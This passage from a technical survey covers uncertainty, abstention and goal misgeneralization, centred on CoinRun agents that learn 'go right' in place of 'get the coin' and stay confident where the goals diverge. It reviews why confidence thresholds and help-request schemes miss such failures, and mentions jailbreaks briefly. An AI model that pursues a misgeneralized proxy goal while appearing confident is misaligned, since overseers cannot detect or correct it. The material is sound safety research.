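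*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from the decision and its loss instead of from the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) agrees that the words are overloaded, and divides expected loss into bias, variance and entropy terms. A learner can't compute the bias term from its own beliefs, because the term depends on comparison with the outside world. A learner that has kept only the wrong goal would presumably have low variance and low entropy at the displaced coin, with most of its loss in the bias term.

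The distinction still matters. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other, as an unknown goal does for the moves at every displaced coin, and that a modeller who misclassifies it may overlook the dependence. If an agent has settled on one of two equally probable goals, the probability of ten wrong moves in a row is 1 in 2. If each move instead had an independent 1 in 2 chance of being wrong, it would be 1 in 1,024. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) note in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds often coexist and interact in engineering, and that decisions depend on modelling both accurately.

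### Two tests for an ambiguous goal

A designer deciding how a system should abstain can use two tests to settle most of what people expect the uncertainty labels to settle. The first is whether the outcome would still be uncertain to someone who knew the true hypothesis. The second, which can give a different result, is whether a feasible query, such as a question to the user, would remove the uncertainty.

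| Case | Would spread remain for someone who knew the true hypothesis? | Would a feasible query remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | yes | no, if everyone sees the same picture |
| Displaced coin, one intended goal | no | yes, a question to the designer |
| Displaced coin, designer out of reach | no | no |
| Annotators who want different things | yes | only by establishing whose wishes count |
| Preference that depends on unrecorded income | yes | yes, a question to the user |
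| Request with many acceptable answers | yes | no, but none is needed |
| Goal that the designer never decided | there is no true hypothesis | yes, but the answer is a new decision |

An agent's uncertainty about an ambiguous goal is still epistemic when it can't reach the designer. Abstaining is less useful in that case, because the agent stops and nobody can supply the answer.

A goal is most clearly noisy when annotators want different things. Suppose many people label examples with a displaced coin, and some want the agent to get the coin while others want it to reach the end. The true hypothesis is then the share of annotators who want the coin, such as 70%. If the learner starts with a uniform prior over this share, half of its expected loss is regret, which more labels gradually remove. Once it knows the share is 70%, it still expects to disagree with the next annotator 30% of the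 time, and more labels won't change that.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as one form of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the model that learns from that feedback. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and developers train the chatbot to get high scores. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool everyone's comparisons. Hidden context can also be a fact that the annotator sees and the model doesn't, such as the date, or a difference in instructions, as when some annotators are told to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness.

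Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and don't want it, the preference model learns to rank other content higher, because the data doesn't include income. Someone who knew the population perfectly would still be unsure what the next student wants. Asking about income would largely remove this uncertainty. But the model would then have to learn two sets of preferences, one of them from only 20% of the users, so part of the noise would become epistemic uncertainty.

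A preference model has to combine the groups' preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer it. Suppose 80% of users are high-income students, who value the other content at 1 and the grant information at 0, and the remaining 20% are low-income students, who value the other content at 0 and the grant information at 10. The grant information has a higher average value than the other content, 2 compared with 0.8, but Borda count ranks the other content higher because 80% of users prefer it.

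Their remedy is to have the model estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a public data set that combines comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. The estimated distributions revealed where the two aims conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide spread of scores made the preference model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The method detects conflict that is present in the data, and the original version of CoinRun has none because every label at every level is consistent with both goals.

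Some ambiguous requests don't need clarification. A user who asks for a short story would accept thousands of different ones, so the entropy of acceptable answers is very high, but the expected loss of giving any of them is close to zero. A system that abstains when entropy is high would ask a needless question, while one that abstains when expected loss is high would write the story.

The hardest case for the two-way split is a goal that the designer never settled. Perhaps the designer pictured an agent running right and collecting the coin, and never considered that the two could conflict. Then there is no fact about what the designer intended when the coin is moved, so neither definition fits, and more data about the designer's past wishes can't settle the question. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discuss a similar case, acknowledging that a reward function may be wrong in rare, distinguishing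 levels. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as underspecified in those levels and still encourage safe behaviour.

When deciding whether to abstain, an agent should probably treat an undecided goal like epistemic uncertainty. It can still ask the designer, who is usually the right person to decide, and act on the answer. But that answer is less stable, because the designer might have answered differently on another day and might reverse the decision after seeing the results. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point about coin tosses, which show a coin's bias only if nobody replaces the coin between tosses. Even a designer with firm wishes can give a misleading answer if it will be combined with other people's answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can then have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

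### Ambiguous requests to language models

Research on language models from 2025 and 2026 mostly classifies ambiguity in a request as aleatoric. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) includes inherently ambiguous phrases in that category. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) justifies the classification on the grounds that a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses because of how the question is worded. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the uncertainty from ambiguous inputs irreducible, though it says that fully separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is difficult.

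*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses the question "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. This seems to conflict with the argument for the displaced coin, because the user presumably has one championship in mind, just as the designer had one goal. The difference is that in these studies the hypothesis is roughly the model's knowledge of the world. A person who knew the winner of every championship still couldn't tell from the text which one the user meant. Different users who type the same words mean different championships, so the spread is noise relative to the text alone. It is "irreducible" in the sense that no amount of training would remove it, although a follow-up question would.

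The two cases also differ in how long an answer remains useful. A single answer from the designer settles the correct move for every displaced coin, but when a user clarifies which championship they meant, the next user's question is still as ambiguous as before. One person's standing instruction, such as to keep a project on schedule, is closer to the displaced coin because the same unknown intention determines many later actions.

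*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split "too crude" for language models but keeps it as a conceptual foundation. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which concerns systems that turn a written description of a planning problem into a mathematical model, uses something much closer to the second test. Before correcting an error, the system checks whether the description supports only one correction. If it does, the system can make the correction alone. Otherwise, it needs the user's input. The test data include the same distinction, so researchers can measure whether a system asks the user at the right times without first deciding which kind of uncertainty is involved.

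The evidence so far mostly suggests that current uncertainty estimates cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance. Many methods sample several answers to a question and measure how much they differ. If a model asked who won "the championship" always gives the winner of the football final, its measured uncertainty is low even though the question is ambiguous. Measured uncertainty can also be high for a clear question, as when the user names an obscure chess tournament and the model guesses a different winner each time.

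*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports the first of these failures in practice. Ambiguous questions that models answered anyway got lower uncertainty scores than questions they answered wrongly. The models tended to commit to an arbitrary reading. Methods based on word probabilities failed because a generic response can fit several readings and so look very probable. Methods based on agreement between samples failed because the samples all used the same reading. Asking a model to state its uncertainty in words worked better for some models, which suggests they had information about the ambiguity that their answers didn't show.

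*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) supports that interpretation. Models could often recognise an ambiguous question when researchers asked them directly whether it was ambiguous, but they rarely mentioned the ambiguity or asked for clarification when given only the question. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made answers considerably more accurate for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, but it also made the models less likely to ask for clarification. Extra information about the world can therefore make a model more willing to answer even when that information doesn't show what the user meant.

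*From Answers to Interpretations* tries to avoid the problem by measuring ambiguity before the model answers, using the possible interpretations of the question. This detected ambiguity better than methods based on answers, with much less computation. It also reduced what the paper calls epistemic leakage, where a model's missing factual knowledge raises the ambiguity score. In the earlier example, the method would count the championships the user might mean, whether or not the model can name the winners.

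Separate information about ambiguity also helps to predict errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) added an ambiguity signal to ordinary uncertainty scores, which improved prediction for every model, data set and uncertainty measure in the study. In the best case, on a set of trivia questions, the combined score ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one about 90% of the time. The improvement suggests that ordinary scores do not already separate ambiguity from ignorance. However, the method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and the study covered only questions in English. A designer could collect such labels for familiar kinds of request, but not for an ambiguity that nobody has noticed, like the one between the coin and the right-hand end.

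## Why confidence stays high where learned goals diverge

An agent that has learned "go to the right-hand end" instead of "get the coin" moves right with about the same confidence whether the coin is ahead of it or behind it. A rule that abstains when confidence is low therefore does not abstain on the inputs where the two goals conflict. Four possible causes are that training keeps a single hypothesis, that designers set thresholds on data where the rival goals agree, that some networks grow more confident far from their training data, and that a network may fail to represent the feature that separates the goals. The third probably matters least in this example, because a level with a displaced coin looks much like the training levels.

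### One hypothesis gives only its own spread of outcomes

Suppose a network scores three moves and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On open ground "right" scores 4 while "left" and "jump" score 0, so the probability of "right" is 0.965. If the network has also learned a slight attraction to coins, a coin on the left might raise the score of "left" to 0.2. The probability of "right" then falls to 0.961, and no useful threshold lies between 0.961 and 0.965.

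The 0.961 describes how an agent heading for the right-hand end would move from here. It leaves out the chance that the right-hand end is the wrong goal, as the single-hypothesis learner did in the earlier comparison of three abstention rules. Reinforcement learning makes the number even harder to interpret as a probability of being correct, because training raises the probability of moves that earned more reward than expected rather than fitting probabilities to the frequency of correct labels.

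An agent can behave predictably even when it meets something new, which makes a diverging goal harder to notice than if the agent behaved erratically. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in sequence. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair. They gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict the agent's more frequent choice in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

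Training had not rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so the agents' preferences came from whatever they had learned about colours and shapes. Brown and Young measured choices over whole episodes rather than the probability of each move, so the result doesn't directly show that the agents were confident. It does show, in a setting other than CoinRun, that agents can still act purposefully when their inputs are unfamiliar.

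The same experiments suggest why an agent might give a coin so little weight. Agents valued the second goal's new feature much less when the goals of the two training stages shared another feature, such as a cross shape, than when the goals shared nothing. Brown and Young connect this to gradient starvation, in which a feature that already predicts success leaves little training signal for others. An agent that already reaches every coin by going right gains almost nothing from learning about coins.

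Their agents generalised more by shape than by colour, while Langosco and colleagues' maze agent went by colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. A designer can't safely assume that agents will always generalise by the same kind of feature.

### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothes

An older test on classifiers separates the two reasons for uncertainty more cleanly than a game does. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built a data set called Dirty-MNIST by adding ambiguous synthetic digits, such as a shape between a 4 and a 9, to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks on both kinds of digit, then showed them pictures of clothing from another collection, Fashion-MNIST.

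The entropy of the softmax probabilities was low on clear digits and high on ambiguous ones, as it should be, but arbitrary on pictures of clothing. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that networks trained on the same data can give the same unfamiliar picture any entropy from low to high. They show this with five small networks on a one-dimensional problem. All five were uncertain where the training labels conflicted, but only some were uncertain in a gap without training data.

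Each of the five networks had settled on one way to fill the gap. Averaging their predictions revealed the disagreement between them, and the ensemble's mutual information was high only in the gap. A single network has no other predictions to compare with, and its entropy in the gap depends on chance details of its training run.

Confidence did help on ordinary benchmarks, however. For a network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes, softmax entropy ranked a photograph of a house number as more uncertain than a CIFAR-10 photograph about 94% of the time. Mukhoti and colleagues' method reached 98%. They argue that the problem is hard to see on such benchmarks because these contain few ambiguous images, so nearly every image with high entropy is unfamiliar. When the training data includes ambiguous digits, high entropy no longer distinguishes those digits from unfamiliar images of clothes.

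Researchers still use the test. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses clear digits as a baseline for low uncertainty, ambiguous digits for aleatoric uncertainty and clothing for epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) also trains on Dirty-MNIST, with 60,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits, and uses Fashion-MNIST for unfamiliar inputs. But a method can pass by detecting that a shoe does not look like a digit, which is easier than detecting that two goals conflict in a level that looks almost normal.

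### Thresholds set where the rival goals agree

Suppose designers choose a threshold, or recalibrate an agent, on 10,000 moves held back from training, all from levels with the coin at the right-hand end. One agent has learned "get the coin" and another "go to the right-hand end". Both give 0.98 to their chosen move and are correct 9,800 times, so both are perfectly calibrated on these moves.

Any procedure that chooses a threshold or a temperature from these outputs and labels makes the same choice for both agents, because the outputs and labels are the same for both. The designers have checked the confidence only where the goals agree. At displaced coins, where the goals diverge, both agents have the same confidence, but one is right 98% of the time and the other 2%.

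Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied a milder form of the problem, using five data sets in which a feature usually, but not always, accompanies the label. In a set of chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for tubes. It then tends to fail on patients with fluid but no tube, who matter most clinically because they may not yet have a diagnosis.

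On all five data sets, abstaining on low-confidence inputs raised average accuracy. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results differed:

- On CelebA, where the task was to tell hair colour from photographs and hair colour correlated with gender, accuracy for this group fell as the classifier abstained more. The more confident the classifier was about someone in the group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
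- On the X-rays, on photographs of birds and on online comments, accuracy for the group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the group improved from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell to 50%. The next-worst group improved from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of its confidence when its answer is wrong. Confidence here is a score that is 0 at even odds and has no upper limit. With a threshold of 1, the classifier abstains when the margin is between −1 and 1, answers correctly when it is 1 or more, and answers incorrectly when it is −1 or less.

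Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 for the common group and −0.5 for a rare group that breaks the correlation.

| Group | Share of inputs | Accuracy if the classifier answers everything | Coverage with a threshold of 1 | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Rare | 5% | 31% | 38% | 18% |
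| Both together | 100% | 81% | 52% | 93% |

A designer who looks only at the bottom row sees a large improvement. But in the rare group, the threshold has removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, because the classifier is mostly wrong there and is more confident in its mistakes. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric margin distributions of a suitable shape, including bell curves, a group's accuracy at full coverage determines whether abstention helps or harms that group.

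They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but abstains without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the weakest group. Measuring confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, gave similar results.

Jones and colleagues changed the training, using a method that improves results for the worst-off group and labels showing which group each training example belonged to. This roughly equalised accuracy before abstention, and abstaining then helped every group. The remedy resembles adding a few randomly placed coins to CoinRun. Both require someone to know already which correlation might break and to have examples in which it does, as Jones and colleagues did. If a displaced coin never occurs in the training or held-back data,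 the table has no row showing the failure.

### Confidence far from the training data

Some networks can become more certain as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large family of classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These classifiers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, or a close variant called leaky ReLU. Their layers can be fully connected, convolutional or residual, but the final layer, which produces the class scores, must be linear.

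The theorem concerns what happens when someone multiplies an input x by a growing number α. For almost every x, the softmax confidence in some class approaches 1 as α grows. The proof is short:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the input's components plus a constant.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line from the origin through x eventually enters a region and stays there.
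3. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one of them gains on all the others.
4. Its lead grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

The main condition is that no two classes have identical weights within a region, because the scores of two such classes would never separate. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. Inputs must also be able to grow without limit.

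With two classes and a lead that grows by 0.5 for each unit of α, the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5α)).

Confidence is 0.73 at α = 2, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves the lead, so the classifier reaches the same values at twice the distance. A reject option based on confidence can't catch these inputs either, because the classifier is most confident on them. By contrast, Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from stored examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those examples.

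Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images of random noise, scaling up the pixel values until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the pixels back into the legal range, more than 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

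Confidence was less extreme on unfamiliar images that had not been scaled. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test photographs, 0.83 on noise and 0.76 on photographs of other kinds of object. These differences were too small for a threshold to separate the groups well. Training the network to be unsure about noise, including the most misleading nearby noise, lowered its confidence on noise to 0.10, the value for a blind guess among ten classes. But its confidence stayed at 0.76 on the photographs of other objects, which differ from the familiar images more subtly than noise does. A displaced coin is also a subtle difference from familiar inputs.

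Later work found the opposite tendency in many networks. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight data sets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions often moved towards a constant, close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this constant is the frequency of each label in training. If there are ten equally common classes, the model moves towards 10% for each, and abstaining below a confidence threshold would work.

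Kang and colleagues trace this to the sizes of the network's internal signals. A trained network's weights mostly respond to patterns common in training. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer, and the network's fixed offsets end up determining the output. The researchers also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs designed to mislead the model, and say they can't yet characterise when the tendency is reliable.

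One experiment used a model's tendency to drift towards a constant prediction to make it abstain. The model learned to predict a reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, an answer chosen blindly has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. If the model's predicted reward for every answer drifts towards −3.5, it will abstain, because the reward for abstaining is higher.

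The same calculation can go wrong in a game where one move is usually correct. If "right" is correct on 85% of training pictures, choosing it regardless of the picture has an expected reward of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, which is better than abstaining. An agent that fell back on this constant prediction would move right, past the coin, with a confidence of 0.85. This is an extrapolation, since Kang and colleagues tested predictors, not agents trained by reward.

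Architecture explains part of the difference between the two findings. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed how layer normalization, a common operation that rescales the signals within a layer, affects infinitely wide networks trained to minimise squared error. Without layer normalization, some training sets produce average outputs that grow without limit, but a single layer of it anywhere in the network keeps the average output bounded for every training set. In small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with layer normalization soon levelled off.

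The result of Ziomek and colleagues rules out the unlimited growth in the argument of Hein and colleagues, but bounded outputs can still give high confidence. If one of two classes has a logit at most 8 higher than the other's, the confidence can still reach 0.9997.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) concludes that both behaviours occur, under different conditions, and that neither kind of network has learned the rule that generates the answers. It adds that a drift to a constant is in some ways more dangerous, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than a runaway one. That is probably true for numerical predictions, but for a classifier with balanced classes, the constant is a visible sign of doubt and is much safer than a runaway output.

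These results all concern inputs that differ greatly from the training data. They matter more for a sensor that can return readings of any size than for a coin that has moved within a familiar scene.

### A network that doesn't represent the coin

A confidence score, or any other score computed from a network's internal features, can reflect only the differences that those features preserve. If a level with the coin behind the agent and a level with no coin there produce the same features, every score based on those features is the same for both levels. Changing the threshold or the formula would not warn the designer of the difference.

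Mukhoti and colleagues discuss an extreme case, feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Their method, DDU, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and uses it to measure how common an input's features are. On this measure, images of clothes and digits overlapped with two older types of network, but not with a residual network that used spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

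The remedy is meant to keep the distance between two inputs' features at least roughly proportional to the distance between the inputs. That helps with pictures of clothes, which differ from digits almost everywhere. It guarantees much less for a coin that covers very few pixels, because two nearly identical pictures may still have nearly identical features. The measure also doesn't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, since both are common in training, so Mukhoti and colleagues use softmax entropy for that.

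If going right always earns the reward, training on reward alone does little to preserve information about the coin in an agent's features. CoinRun allows a fairly direct test of whether that information is lost.

### An agent that asks for help too late

Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask for help when its confidence was low. They trained this agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places, to stand in for a human expert. The first agent then played levels with random coin positions, generated from 1,000 seeds. Each time it asked for help, the second agent chose its move for that step.

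The agent draws each move at random according to its probabilities, so the chosen move isn't always the most probable one. Trinh and colleagues tried five confidence scores:

- the highest probability of any move
- the highest raw score of any move, before softmax
- the probability of the chosen move
- the raw score of the chosen move
- the entropy of all the move probabilities.

They recorded each score on ordinary training levels and set the thresholds at percentiles of those scores. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks whenever its highest probability is lower than it was on 80% of training steps. They then compared the methods at equal rates of asking, because the cost of an expert's time varies between applications. An agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise.

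A threshold at a given percentile led to requests on very nearly the same percentage of steps in the new levels. For example, the 20th percentile gives requests on 20% of training steps by construction, and it gave requests on about 20% of steps when the coins were displaced. The agent's overall confidence had therefore hardly changed, even though it was now pursuing the wrong goal in most levels. An overall rate could hide changes at particular moments, so it also matters where the agent made its requests.

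The agent's requests for help came mostly at the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed from training. It usually ran past and asked for help once it had reached the end and nothing had happened. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises at this point that there is no coin. Its low confidence could also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve the coin. In training the level always ended at the coin beside the wall, so the agent had never stood there with the game still running, and a policy of going right gives it no useful action at a wall.

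All five scores did better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. Even late requests can help, presumably because the expert can lead the agent back. But all five did clearly worse than asking at random with a fixed probability at every step.

Random requests work because they are spread over the whole level. If an agent asks for help on a random 20% of steps, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of asking at least once in the ten steps before it reaches the coin. If it makes all of those requests at the wall instead, the expert can't influence it before it runs past the coin. A confidence score that does worse than random requests does so because it directs help away from the place where the goals conflict.

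Trinh and colleagues next tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map training observations into as small a sphere as possible and treats an input as anomalous if it lands far from the centre. One version used the raw image, and the other used features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. The image version barely beat the five confidence scores, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels compared with the background and the monsters. The feature version did better, about as well as random requests. Its requests were spread throughout the level, but the researchers found no connection between them and the appearance of the coin. This spread, which also helps random requests, may explain its success.

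### Two selectors trained on the test levels

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two selectors, which choose at each step whether the agent or the expert moves. They trained both directly on levels with displaced coins, which a designer couldn't normally do because it requires having the unfamiliar levels in advance. Both selectors far outperformed every other method and did better than the expert playing alone.

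| What the selector receives | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The selector that receives the image requests help only when there is a coin. The one that receives the agent's features requests help more often when there is no coin than when there is one. It tends to do so near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so help at a ledge often leads to the coin even if the selector can't detect it.

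Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't capture the coin's existence. The comparison is good evidence for a slightly weaker claim, that this information was either missing from the features or hard to extract from them. Both selectors learned with the same algorithm on the same kind of levels, and both would have gained from noticing coins, but only the one with access to the image noticed them.

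The experiment cannot establish that information about the coin is missing from the network. The selector might have learned the ledge strategy first and never learned to use the coin, just as the original agent learned to go right. Its features also came from a single late layer, and an earlier layer might still encode the coin. Training a small classifier to predict the coin's position from each layer would be a more direct test. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues also seem to have been slightly attracted to the coin, which is some evidence that the information isn't completely absent.

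Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value a location. All five confidence scores in the help-request study come from the actor's outputs, and the critic's estimate might change at a different moment.

The 1,000 seeds make the averages fairly reliable for the agent that Trinh and colleagues trained, but they don't show how much a second training run would differ. The experiment also covers only one game and one training algorithm. An agent trained from scratch on reward alone may discard whatever doesn't affect its reward. Training a network first to describe images or predict the next frame would have favoured representing coins, but the network's confidence might still stay high because it pursues a single goal.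 The language models that could recognise an ambiguous question but rarely mentioned the ambiguity seem to be in that position.

### Later tests of asking for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, the main successor to the CoinRun study. The benchmark covers 19 environments: three simple grid worlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a robot arm. An agent that has mastered its training tasks meets harder or unfamiliar ones and can hand control to an expert at any step. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when to do so.

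The benchmark includes CoinRun but doesn't repeat the displaced-coin test. Its agents go from easy levels to hard ones, so they mostly fail for lack of skill. The results show how well low confidence works as a signal when the agent doesn't know how to proceed, which ought to be the more favourable case.

Even so, no method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, with a probability the designer tunes in advance, was again surprisingly strong. Scores based on the agent's outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. In three environments, confidence scores or, in one case, an anomaly detector came close to the best possible result. These were a grid world with a door and a key, an environment with lava to cross, and a climbing game with gaps unlike those in training. In all three, the agent had learned what to aim for but was uncertain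 how to get there.

Danesh and colleagues also trained selectors on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, selectors that received the raw observations did better than those limited to the agent's internal features or move probabilities. The difference was small in the grid worlds, where the input is simple enough for the agent's features to contain most of it. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire useful uncertainty information that is easy to extract. This extends the CoinRun finding to many more tasks, though most of the agents were again trained with PPO.

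The benchmark also tests how much the results depend on choosing a threshold from training-like data. A designer can't normally see the test tasks, so Danesh and colleagues simulated them by undertraining a copy of the agent and having the full agent act as its expert. They chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on the training tasks, then compared it with one chosen using the real test conditions. Using the real conditions improved the result very little in most environments, though CoinRun was one of two clear exceptions.

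A badly placed threshold was therefore seldom the main problem. Replacing the whole rule with a selector trained on the test tasks produced substantial gains in 10 environments. On a robot task of packing pairs of objects, the weakest such selector used only the agent's move probabilities and scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary threshold. The probabilities contained useful information that a single cut-off couldn't exploit, so poor features can't explain every failure.

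*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) supports the same conclusion for language-model agents. It gives them database and programming tasks that they can't complete correctly without asking a question. The agents can ask, but they fail to detect the ambiguity or don't act on it. When Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, was trained with rewards for detecting ambiguity and asking targeted questions, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on either kind of task also improved performance on the other.

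They conclude that current models could learn when to ask but haven't been trained to. Ordinary training rewards completing a task and doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. But teaching an agent when to ask requires tasks in which someone has already identified what is missing. On the original CoinRun levels, an agent rewarded for asking only when necessary would learn not to ask.

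## Detecting disagreement on inputs unlike the training data

A confidence threshold fails when the coin is moved because it depends only on the one goal the agent has learned. A designer can instead search for a second hypothesis that fits the training data equally well but gives different answers on the new inputs. If one exists, the training data don't determine the answer and the agent should abstain. The separability test for linear classifiers runs this search on one input at a time, and later methods extend it to batches of inputs and to neural networks.

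### Rejectron

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents Rejectron, an algorithm for inputs that may differ from the training data in any way, even if an adversary chooses them. It needs labelled training examples, a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and a class of hypotheses that contains the true labelling rule, which must be the same for training and test inputs. The basic version assumes two possible labels and no label noise.

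1. Train an ordinary classifier, h, on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that gives the same answer as h on every training input and a different answer on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. If the rival differs from h on no more than a small share ε of the batch, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain wherever the rival and h differ, set those inputs aside and return to step 2.

Suppose the agent has learned the rule h, "go to the right-hand end", ε is 1%, and 300 of 1,000 new levels have a displaced coin. This example leaves out forks because they are noisy. "Get the coin" matches h on every training level but differs from it on 30% of the new ones, so the agent abstains on all 300. If only 5 of the 1,000 levels had a displaced coin, the two rules would differ on 0.5% of them, which is below ε, so Rejectron would stop at once and the agent would run past all five coins.

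Step 2 needs only a training algorithm that finds the classifier with the fewest errors. With 1,000 training examples and 1,000 new inputs, the designer makes 1,001 copies of each training example, labelled as h labels it. The designer then adds one copy of each remaining new input, labelled the opposite of how h labels it, and trains on the combined data. Contradicting h on one training example would add 1,001 errors, but contradicting it on the new inputs can avoid at most 1,000. The best classifier for this data therefore agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining new inputs as possible, as step 2 requires.

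The limit on errors holds because the true rule fits the training data, which makes it eligible as a rival. If h answered more than a fraction ε of the new inputs incorrectly, the true rule would differ from h on all of those inputs, and Rejectron would not have stopped.

It is harder to show that the learner doesn't simply abstain on everything. It never abstains on a training input, because every rival agrees with h there. For a limited class, this carries over to most fresh inputs from the same source. Goldwasser and colleagues measure the size of the class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane. Take n training examples and n new inputs, and set ε to

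√((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the new inputs and the abstention rate on inputs like those in training are then both at most ε. For lines in a plane and δ = 0.05, ε is 9.3% with 10,000 examples and 1.1% with a million. Making ε ten times smaller takes roughly 100 times as much data, compared with about 10 times when the training inputs and new inputs have the same distribution. For some hypothesis classes, no algorithm can do substantially better.

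No such limit can hold for abstentions after deployment, because the training data might not determine the right answer for any of the new inputs. The abstention rate after deployment is at most the rate on inputs like the training data plus the share of inputs that are unlike it. If 30% of levels now have a displaced coin, the agent abstains on at most a little more than 30% of levels. If every level is of a new kind, it may abstain on all of them.

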